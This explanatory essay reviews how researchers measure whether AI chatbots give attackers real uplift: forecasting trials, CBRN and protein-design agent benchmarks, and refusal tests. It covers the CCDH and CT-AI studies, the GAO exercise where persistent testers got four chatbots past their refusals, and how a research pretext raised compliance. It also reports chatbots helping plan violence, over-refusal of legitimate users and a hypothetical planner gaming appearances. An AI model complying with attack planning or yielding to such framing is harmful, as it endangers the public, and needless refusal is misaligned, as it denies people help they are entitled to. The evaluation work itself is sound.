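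*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models in general are plausibly predictors of this kind. Someone can describe the start of a project and ask for a report as if written a year later, and the model must then predict what probably happened in between. But it predicts what people would observe, which may differ from what is true. For example, a planner that always picks the action a model predicts will make the most people happy may pick one that only makes people look happy on camera.

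### Why this help is hard to measure

A forecast affects a plan only if it changes a decision. An organiser who has already chosen Saturday gains nothing from an accurate prediction that Saturday is better. A long plan may contain only two or three decisions that a forecast could change, so a model's average accuracy over a hundred questions is a poor guide to its effect on the plan.

Nobody may carry out a harmful plan to see whether it works, so experts have to grade it, as they did for Gupta and colleagues. A prediction therefore scores well when it agrees with the experts, and a model that correctly predicted something they had missed would lose marks.

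Most of the questions also have innocent uses. An ice-cream seller, a safety officer and someone planning harm might all ask whether rain will reduce a crowd. Red teamers look for harmful content, and the answer to that question contains none. Developers can't tell from chat logs which forecasts helped a dangerous person, and a filter strict enough to stop all such forecasts would block much ordinary use.

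Finally, a wrong forecast can make a plan worse by leading someone to abandon a good option, and such losses can cancel out other people's gains in a trial's average.

### A choice between two options

A hypothetical example shows why accuracy and uplift can differ. A planner must choose between two options, exactly one of which works. The planner's own judgement is right with probability p, and an independent forecast is right with probability q. When the two agree, the planner has no reason to switch. When they disagree, the planner should follow whichever is right more often. Someone who always follows their own judgement succeeds with probability p, and someone who always follows the forecast succeeds with probability q, so the best result is the larger of the two:

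uplift = max(p, q) − p

| Planner's accuracy (p) | Forecast's accuracy (q) | Best success rate | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

The forecast that is right 75 percent of the time doesn't help the planner with good judgement, but it greatly helps the one who is nearly guessing. Forecasting accuracy alone is therefore not a measure of uplift. The formula also works only if planners know whether to trust the forecast or their own judgement. A planner who is right 80 percent of the time but always defers to the forecast loses 5 percentage points of accuracy.

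Two changes to the example make the weaker forecast useful. The first is to add an accurate statement of confidence to each forecast. Suppose the forecasts are right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 55 percent of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 75 percent, but a planner can follow them on the first half and ignore them on the second, and so succeed 87.5 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore check whether a model's stated confidence shows which of its forecasts are reliable.

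In the second, the planner may also decide to do nothing. With p at 0.80 and q at 0.75, the planner and the forecast agree 65 percent of the time. The planner is right about 92 percent of the time when they agree, but only 57 percent when they disagree. A cautious planner who goes ahead only when the two agree will fail much less often, even though the forecast never changed which option they preferred. A trial that forces everyone to choose one of the two options would miss this benefit.

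### Esvelt's test with an unpublished hazard

At least one small trial has tested prediction in a dangerous field. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Specialists had written a 299-page report on the hazard but had not yet published it, so neither the participants nor the model could look up the answer.

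Esvelt randomly assigned ten people to use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and two to use only web search. Everyone had an hour. He scored their answers out of 100 with a rubric based on the unpublished report. The people with the model averaged 28.5 and the two without it averaged 43.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. A 2010 magazine article, graded the same way, scored 36.

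The control group had only two people, so one well-read participant could account for most of the gap. The trial therefore doesn't show that the model made people's predictions worse, but the transcripts show how it could have. The model often made a confident but wrong claim, and participants tended to accept it and so overlook several important factors.

Esvelt, who already knew the report's conclusion, then questioned the model himself while trying not to give hints. He asked for examples and told it to reconsider its claims, whether or not they were right. After 15 minutes he had it summarise the conversation, and the summary scored 80.2. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, scored about 5 under the same conditions. So Sonnet could make much better predictions than the ten biologists had got from it. Esvelt acknowledges that his questions may have contained hints, and that knowing the answer helped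 him avoid irrelevant topics.

From this, Esvelt proposes four stages. At the first, a model can't reason correctly about a new hazard even with guidance from someone who knows about it, and at the second it can do so only with that guidance. At the third stage it can help an expert who doesn't know about the hazard, and at the fourth it can help an unskilled person. Testing with an informed expert might therefore give early warning, although Esvelt cautions that a new model could skip a stage. His evidence comes from one hazard and two models, both from 2024.

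The grading also has weaknesses. Copies of Sonnet scored all the answers, including Sonnet's own summary, and may have favoured its wording. The rubric recorded what specialists had concluded, since nobody had observed the consequences, so a high score means only that an answer agreed with an expert forecast. The specialists' conclusion was at least far from obvious, because the 43 people who wrote the report and a related article had all started out sceptical. Participants didn't have to make any choices based on their predictions, so the study measured only the first part of what a planner would gain.

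### Agents that run prediction software

Some predictions come from specialised programs. Biologists use software trained on laboratory data to predict things such as the shape of a protein. Most of these programs take some skill to run, but a language-model agent might run one for someone who lacks that skill.

RAND's 2026 study of such agents, by Lee and colleagues, tested whether seven models released between February and April 2026 could choose a suitable program and then operate it. Of the 61 questions about choosing a program, 32 asked which one performs a certain function, and 29 described a design problem. When the simpler function questions were multiple choice, with 53 programs as options, six of the seven models scored above 80 percent. Many scores on the design problems were between about 30 and 70 percent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly every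 question also did worse on the design problems.

The agents then tried to operate two programs, making ten attempts at each version of a task. One task was to reproduce a calculation from a published paper. The other was to demonstrate the basic steps of designing a protein. Lee and colleagues checked whether the agent had followed those steps, not whether the protein would work. Many agents succeeded often but not every time, and one mistake in handling data could ruin an otherwise sensible attempt. An attentive user might have caught some of these mistakes.

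Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological information in the instructions, to imitate users with different levels of expertise. More information didn't reliably help, and on one task the agents did worse as the instructions became more detailed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which the researchers expected to be among the strongest models, refused or ran into filters on most of the riskier tasks, so their scores on those tasks are weak evidence of their ability.

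The report describes its design questions as measuring the "marginal uplift" that agents may provide. The questions can't measure that without a control group, and Lee and colleagues list human baselines as future work. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tested six models on a longer stretch of protein-design work, from finding data to interpreting a prediction program's output. Three of the models refused every task, and the others were inconsistent at planning and at using biological information. ABLE concludes that current models can lower the barriers to protein design. That is plausible, but it scored only agents working alone.

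*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested both models and human experts on tasks that included writing a program to make a laboratory robot carry out a routine procedure. On that task, nine experts working without AI for up to five hours averaged 0.20 out of 1, while two of the models scored 1 in all ten runs. The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much better people do with a model's help, because nobody did the task that way. Someone who could get a working program from a colleague or a supplier would also gain little from a model's help.

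The same study shows why the missing condition matters. In a laboratory check, an assistant loaded an older model's programs onto a real robot and passed any error messages back to the model. All three experiments succeeded, a better record than the model had working alone in simulation.

A test of this kind should also separate the agent's contribution from the prediction software's. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) includes both human baselines and baselines without a language model in its 76 tasks. In the two-option example, suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time and the planner's own judgement is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who can already run the software reaches 90 percent without an agent, so the agent adds nothing to their success rate.

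Someone who can't run the software depends on how often the agent runs it correctly. If the agent does so 70 percent of the time and otherwise returns a forecast no better than a coin toss, its forecasts are right 78 percent of the time, and the uplift is zero. But if the user can tell when a run has failed and falls back on their own judgement, the forecasts they use are right 87 percent of the time. The uplift can therefore depend as much on whether failures are easy to notice as on how often they happen.

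### How well models forecast real events

Researchers have much better evidence about ordinary events, such as elections and interest rates, because the outcomes eventually become known. They often use the Brier score, where lower is better. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80 percent forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

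By this measure, models have improved quickly. In late 2025 the superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 points on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* described that lead as about a year of progress. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times's *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth. The cup is a seasonal tournament on a large forecasting website.

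The most direct comparison is Metaculus's contest between professional forecasters and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. In the 2026 contest, however, a team of all 274 systems lost by about 12 points, and four of the professionals outscored every individual system.

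Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, mostly working alone and with few updates, and that the institute has to extrapolate from those results. It also objects that the questions are unlike those decision-makers ask. Both objections are reasonable, and the institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. But Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large victories on Metaculus, and the latest results have made that argument out of date. The best systems now seem roughly as good as very good human forecasters on questions of this type.

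That does not show how much they add to what people already know. For many of its questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none reliably beat the price they had been given. An accurate forecast that matches a public price gives no uplift to someone who can look up the price. However, a private plan has no market, so the planner may have only their own guess to compare with the model's.

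To choose between options, a planner also has to predict what would happen if they took each one, which is a harder type of question. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such conditional questions about a year earlier and found models significantly worse at them. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought models had probably not caught up with top superforecasters on these questions.

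Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Festivals with more stewards probably have more injuries, because they are bigger. A model that had learned this pattern could accurately predict more injuries at a festival with many stewards, but an organiser who therefore hired fewer would make the event more dangerous. The organiser needs to know how hiring more stewards would affect the number of injuries, and records of past festivals don't directly show that.

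Some evidence indicates that people forecast better with a model's help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. This experiment is closer to an uplift trial than a contest between people and machines would be, but it measured forecasts, not the decisions people based on them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts well may now be harder than producing them. He also estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. That speed could matter more than a slight gain in accuracy to a planner with many small decisions.

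### Harmless ways to measure it

Researchers could measure this kind of uplift on harmless tasks whose outcomes they can check. Forecasting researchers already use some of the methods below. Applying them to planning assistance is an inference from that work, and no published trial of attack planning seems to have used them.

One established method is to ask about past events whose outcomes are known. It is quick, but a model may have read about the outcome during training or find it through a search. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores between models that didn't know the outcome and models told to pretend they didn't. The events therefore must be more recent than the model's training data, and the model's searches must cover only documents from before the outcome. The same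 restriction should apply to the people in the trial, who may remember the news.

Past events are also limited as a test of choices because history usually shows what happened after only one of the options. Researchers could instead use experiments that tried both. Charities, for instance, sometimes send two versions of an appeal to randomly chosen halves of a mailing list and count the donations. Participants could predict which version raised more, with or without a model, and researchers could check their answers against the counts. This suggestion is also an inference, but it would test the relevant ability, which is predicting how other people respond.

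Planning tasks in a simulator would offer more control. Participants could plan the entrances and timetable of an imaginary festival, and software could simulate each plan many times and measure how long the queues were. Researchers could invent new rules for each trial so that no model had seen the answers. They could also avoid that problem by using unpublished results from harmless experiments, which would keep the best feature of Esvelt's design while replacing his experts' conclusions with observed results. Researchers would still need to find out separately whether performance on harmless tasks predicts performance on harmful ones.

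Whatever the task, researchers should record each person's choice and confidence before and after they see the forecast. This too is a proposal based on the two-option example. Suppose participants make 200 decisions, with p at 0.80 and q at 0.90. They start with 160 right answers and disagree with the forecast about 52 times. If they follow it each time, they correct 36 wrong answers and change 16 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain is 20 decisions out of 200, or 0.10, which matches the formula. If they follow it in only half of the disagreements, the gain is 0.05. A trial that recorded only the final choices would show the gain but not the 16 right answers that participants changed to wrong ones.

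With about 200 independent decisions, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10. They would also need a control group that reconsiders its choices without the model, which Amazon's trial lacked for revised plans. Participants should be allowed not to go ahead, so that the trial can detect whether a forecast helps people avoid failures. Researchers could also deliberately give some participants poor forecasts and explain this afterwards. If people follow the poor forecasts as readily as the good ones, a model's uplift will depend heavily on how often it is confidently wrong.

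## Testing whether public chatbots refuse

Good advice or an accurate forecast can help an attacker only if the chatbot provides it. Refusal tests measure how often the public version of a chatbot gives such help. Two organisations published substantial refusal tests in 2026, both covering attacks with guns, knives and explosives. Developers' own trials provide hardly any evidence about these attacks.

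### Ten chatbots and 18 scenarios

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, published *Killer Apps*, a test it ran with CNN. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and questioned ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel* reports that they used 18 scenarios, nine in the United States and nine in Ireland, including school attacks, assassinations and bombings. In each scenario they first hinted at violent intentions and then asked about possible targets and weapons.

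The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence 12 percent of the time. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* says they helped 80 percent of the time. That may be a mix-up with another result. Kaun (2026) shows in CCDH's own slides that eight of the ten chatbots, or 80 percent, helped in more than half of their tests.

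The New Republic also gives the total number of responses, 720. If CCDH divided them evenly, each chatbot gave 72, or four per scenario. A blog post, *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, reproduces CCDH's key findings. Its percentages for individual chatbots all correspond to whole numbers out of 72, as does the Irish Examiner's figure for ChatGPT:

| Chatbot | Published result | Implied count out of 72 |
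|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses | 72 |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% | 70 |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% | 44 |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in 54% | 39 |
| Claude | Refused in 68% | 49 |
| Claude | Discouraged violence in 76% | 55 |

Claude discouraged violence in 55 responses and refused in 49, so at least six responses discouraged the user without refusing. Across the study, 12 percent of the 720 responses, or about 86, discouraged violence. Most of these came from Claude, and the other nine chatbots produced roughly 30, about 5 percent of their responses. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, was the only chatbot that explicitly encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases.

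Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. That matters when comparing chatbots with similar results, such as Claude and My AI. Even if all the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as theirs about 9 percent of the time. The responses weren't fully independent, because several came from each scenario. If a chatbot responded the same way to every question in a scenario, its 72 responses would be no more informative than 18. But chance can't explain why Perplexity helped every time and Claude usually refused.

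OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model, which had responded appropriately to some of the questions. Results like these become dated quickly, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. Kaun reports that in an earlier CCDH test on self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, 53 percent of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43 percent for an older model.

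### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published its Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark in July 2026. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, an average of about 90 per model. Each response was a reply to a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get past a refusal. Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), written by the benchmark's director, reports that the pilot covered 26 of the 152 listed types of misuse.

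The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. The next most common response, at 15 percent, was hedged compliance, which opens with a refusal or warning and then provides the content anyway. For example, a chatbot might tell an organiser it can't advise on holding a festival on a frozen lake because the ice may break, then give a complete plan for one. A tester who checked only the opening words would count this as a refusal. Counting all hedged compliance that way would have raised the measured refusal rate to 72 percent.

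The overall rate includes two models whose safeguards other people had removed. These models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Without them, the refusal rate rises to about 61 percent across the other 25 models, assuming every model received the same number of questions.

Of all responses, 43 percent were not full refusals, but only around a third gave usable help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) warns that a refusal rate alone does not measure safety, because the severity of the help matters too. A chatbot that answers half of all harmful requests vaguely may be less dangerous than one that refuses 95 percent and answers the rest in expert detail.

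Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests involving explosives, but only about a third of those involving edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Avoiding detection and organising the work are a large part of planning, so a chatbot that refuses most weapons questions can still help a lot with planning. Hadley suggests that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

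The category figures depend on few questions, because each model gave only 90 responses across 26 types of misuse, which is three or four per type. If all the models received the same questions, one unusually worded question could noticeably change the rate for its category.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and the two altered models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether anyone can download a model's weights did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That conclusion is tentative because the sample included only four closed models. Claude's result is more convincing because CCDH also ranked it first using different methods.

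The organisation describes its benchmark as the first built specifically to test for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Scale AI's FORTRESS, a broader benchmark of safeguards, also has a section on political violence and terrorism.

### What the user says about their intentions

Tech Against Terrorism worded each request in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent, although the technical content stayed the same.

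This finding suggests that safeguards rely heavily on what people say about themselves, and attackers can easily lie. But real researchers ask such questions too, and the benchmark counts any help they would get as a failure. Hadley calls all the figures lower bounds because the questions were simple and the testers never persisted. That makes sense for an attacker who keeps trying, but less so for the research framing, where some of the answers may have been appropriate.

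CCDH's questions raise the opposite problem, because many of them would be ordinary if asked alone. Parents need school maps, and hunters ask about rifles. The earlier conversation made the questions alarming. Meta acknowledged this difficulty when it replied that it was improving its AI's ability to recognize intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign". A test that puts each question in a separate conversation can't show whether a chatbot connects a harmless question with an earlier threat.

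According to Kaun, Claude refused after detecting violent intent. In one refusal quoted in the Irish Examiner, My AI's only stated reason was that it could not provide information about buying guns. It might have given a licensed hunter the same answer. CCDH's score gives both kinds of refusal equal credit. To tell them apart, researchers could repeat each conversation with the hints of violence removed and the final question unchanged. A chatbot that recognises intent should refuse in the original conversation and answer in the edited one.

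Even the best chatbot of this kind would help an attacker who gave no hint of their intentions. CCDH's results therefore show how chatbots respond to people who reveal theirs, as some attackers (especially young ones) do, but not how much help a careful attacker could get.

### Users who keep trying

A chatbot that first refuses to help plan an attack may still help later. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. All four initially resisted, but in less than 12 hours of testing, each provided information that could help with an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

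FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that the GAO ran only one test on each chatbot. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the chatbots. Like other red teaming, the exercise doesn't show how often a determined user would get help.

OpenAI later gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and the model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified these results. Repeating old requests is also an easier test than a new one by the original investigators, who could have changed their approach when the model refused.

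Long conversations may also radicalise users. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against violent extremism, has developed a benchmark called Elevate with the nonprofit Digital Public Square. Elevate assesses how chatbots behave in conversation, according to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* Jankowicz (2026) reports in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that the foundation tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising users. This risk needs a separate score because someone can become more committed to violence without receiving any help with planning.

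### A web search as the comparison

None of these tests had a control group. CCDH counted a response as help whether or not the user could have found the same facts in a minute with a search engine. Anthropic raised a similar objection to the GAO's test. The GAO agreed that a test with a control group would have value, but replied that it had not set out to find out whether chatbots make planning faster.

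OpenAI objected that it was often unclear which parts of the GAO's plans came from ChatGPT. The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. The GAO, which consulted experts, concluded that the plans were "largely viable", but people with less experience might have assembled worse plans from the same responses.

Tech Against Terrorism did try to account for public information. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person would find in a similar amount of time, and graders compared that material with the model's response. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond public information, and nine gave technically accurate, actionable content.

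This comparison improves on counting refusals. Hadley calls the difference "uplift", but it measures how two sets of information differ, not what people achieve with them. The software may also be a poor substitute for a person with a search engine, who can follow a promising lead or give up too early. The figure of 15 models also depends on how many questions each was asked, because a model that rarely gives such an answer is more likely to do so at least once in 200 attempts than in 20.

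### Deciding what counts as help

Graders have to decide which responses count as help. Suppose a chatbot declines to name a target but explains in general terms why some events have weaker security than others. One grader may count that as a refusal and another as planning assistance. If a fifth of responses are borderline in this way, two reasonable sets of graders could report refusal rates 20 percentage points apart for the same chatbot. Publishing how often graders disagreed would show how much a ranking of chatbots depends on these decisions.

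Capability also complicates the grading, because a weak model may try to help and get everything wrong. Hadley recommends measuring willingness to help separately from the uplift a response provides, because willingness and uplift need different remedies. Conversely, refusals can hide a model's full ability from researchers trying to measure it, as they probably did in RAND's trial.

The organisations behind the tests also have an interest in the results. CCDH wants the European Union to apply its Digital Services Act to all chatbots, and Tech Against Terrorism offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their testing. Alarming results help both organisations, and reassuring results help the developers. These interests don't justify dismissing either side's findings, but they are a reason to want both sides to disclose their counts and grading rules and let vetted outsiders see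 the responses. The GAO had less obvious reason to favour a particular answer, although it ran its test at the request of a senator who has since called for new AI laws.

### The cost of refusing

A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score on either test, but it would be useless. Over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests, therefore has to count against a safeguard. The CT-AI benchmark can't measure over-refusal because all its questions were harmful by design.

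Because dangerous users are rare, a safeguard can wrongly refuse far more questions than it correctly refuses. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about security at public events, and 100 of those questions come from people planning harm. If a safeguard blocks 90 percent of the harmful questions and 1 percent of the others, it refuses 90 harmful questions and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 wrong refusals for each correct one. The people wrongly refused could include stewards, journalists and festival organisers.

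Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. A refused organiser can usually call the council, while help with a mass killing could lead to deaths. A high ratio may therefore be justified for the most dangerous subjects, but it is harder to justify for maps or timetables. Developers also have options besides a flat refusal. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude often included crisis or suicide-prevention resources when it refused, which may help a distressed teenager more than a refusal alone.

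A fair test would pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one and report how often the chatbot answers the harmful requests and how often it refuses the harmless ones. If two chatbots each refuse 90 percent of the harmful requests, the one that refuses fewer harmless requests is better.

### What zero failures can show

Testers sometimes find no failures, but the chatbot may still fail occasionally. If a chatbot fails on average once per 100 harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. So after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

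The general formula for this upper limit, with n trials and no failures, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The first row gives the number of questions each model was asked per type of misuse in the CT-AI Benchmark. A model that refused all four questions of one type could still answer other questions of that type more than half the time. The second row gives the number of responses per chatbot in CCDH's test.

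A failure rate of 1 percent would let through about 10,000 of every million harmful requests. One person can also ask repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Developers also monitor accounts and ban people, partly because a ban can end a series of attempts that refusals alone would not.

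These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what real users ask. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the chatbot always responds to a question the same way, only 30 of them are independent and the upper limit is close to 10 percent, not 1 percent.

Running three million trials and grading the responses is seldom practical. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed estimating rare failures from a smaller test. Language models generate text partly at random, so a question that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. The method estimates that probability for each test question, measures how the highest probability rises as questions are added, and extends the trend to the much larger number of questions that users will ask.

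For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 100,000 questions would have a 1 in 100 chance, even though an ordinary test of 1,000 questions would probably have found no failures. The weakness of this method is that the pattern may not continue. Test questions may not resemble real ones, and a determined attacker looks for the questions most likely to work.

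### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

Police investigations, court records and lawsuits describe several attackers who used chatbots. In January 2025, a 37-year-old man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Security Management reports that, according to investigators' logs, he had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. Neither Security Management nor the Irish Examiner mentions OpenAI intervening before the explosion.

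In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, according to a Global Network on Extremism and Technology analysis cited in Security Management. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT, based on Finnish court records cited by CCDH.

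The provider's role is best documented in the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which Kaun says killed eight people and injured 25. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's use of ChatGPT months earlier, and the company had banned the account. It did not tell the police, saying the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning". Digital Public Square reports that this decision went against recommendations from OpenAI's safety team. After the ban, the attacker opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

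The family of a child wounded in the shooting is suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave the attacker information, guidance and assistance, and acted as a trusted confidant. No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI has since promised the Canadian government that it will get better at detecting people who evade bans and the most dangerous users.

CCDH's scenarios partly resemble these attacks, since they include school stabbings and shootings, and the researchers posed as boys only three years younger than the Pirkkala attacker. But a short test conversation is very different from months of use, during which a person may ask hundreds of ordinary questions and mention violence only occasionally. CT-AI's single questions differ even more. Its results by subject are more relevant, since the Las Vegas attacker asked about evading the police, and models complied with most of CT-AI's requests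 about operational security.

The Tumbler Ridge case also involves safeguards that refusal tests don't measure. OpenAI detected the user and banned them, but the ban was easy to evade and nobody warned the police. To test those measures, investigators would have to behave suspiciously over time and see whether the company noticed, whether they could evade a ban and whether anyone reported them. The GAO's test provided a little evidence of this kind. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended.

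Reporting more users would also have drawbacks. Meta says it contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks, but does not say how many of those reports concerned a real plan. As with refusals, even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if real attackers are rare enough. A mistaken report is far more serious for the user than a mistaken refusal, because it can bring a visit from the police.

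### Why these cases don't measure uplift

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in terrorism, extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. They show that people have already used AI this way, but not that AI caused any of the deaths, because some or all of the attackers might have done the same thing without it.

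Chatbots are so popular that some attackers would consult them even if they were no help, so finding that an attacker used one doesn't show that it helped. If 30 percent of people use a chatbot regularly and attackers are no different, investigators will find chatbot use in the records of about 30 attackers out of 100. Comparing how often those 30 and the other 70 succeeded wouldn't show whether chatbots helped either, because people who research an attack thoroughly may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to succeed, whether or not its advice is any good.

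The known cases are also a biased sample. Hadley points out that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to a charge. Some attackers may have used a chatbot without anyone discovering it, and others may have given up after a refusal, leaving no attack to investigate. A saved conversation can also help the police stop a plot, so consulting a chatbot could reduce an attacker's chance of success.

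Researchers disagree about how much generative AI will help terrorists. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, whose 2026 article Hadley discusses, argue that it makes them more efficient without transforming what they can do. Hadley mostly agrees but replies that small advantages add up, especially for an isolated person who also gets encouragement. Thirty cases can't settle this, partly because stabbings and shootings need so little technical skill that a chatbot might have its largest effect on someone's resolve or timing.

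Investigators could learn more by comparing an attacker's conversations with everything else the person did. They would learn something useful if the attacker had failed to find an answer elsewhere, got it from a chatbot, and then changed the plan. Even then, they would have to judge whether the attacker would have found another way.

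## Combining capability results with refusal results

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how useful its help would be to an attacker and how often the attacker would get it.

The simplest way to combine the two results is to treat each as a yes or a no:

| | Usually refuses | Usually complies |
|---|---|---|
| Can help with a harmful plan | Release only if the safeguards also hold up against persistent users, and keep testing them | Don't release until the safeguards are better |
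| Can't help much | Release, but check whether the refusals block legitimate questions | Release with ordinary safeguards, and test capability again after each upgrade |

A developer that knows only the refusal rate can't tell a dangerous model with good safeguards from a harmless one that often refuses. Only the first becomes a serious problem if its safeguards fail. For a model in the bottom row, a developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* calls this an inability case. An inability case requires results from a helpful-only model.

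A model's row can depend on the user. WDBO, an American news outlet, reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic therefore aimed their safeguards mainly at novices, having been unable to rule out that Opus 4 could give them dangerous help. Models with the same weights can also fall in different columns. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has broader filters, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One capability result therefore applies to both, but each needs its own refusal test.

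The hardest decisions concern models in the top left cell. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that four companies have said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that they have responded with safeguards. But CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the British institute found testers could get past the safeguards of every system it examined. Developers of these models therefore have to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and whether that is enough to stop an attacker.

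### Treating safeguards as lost time

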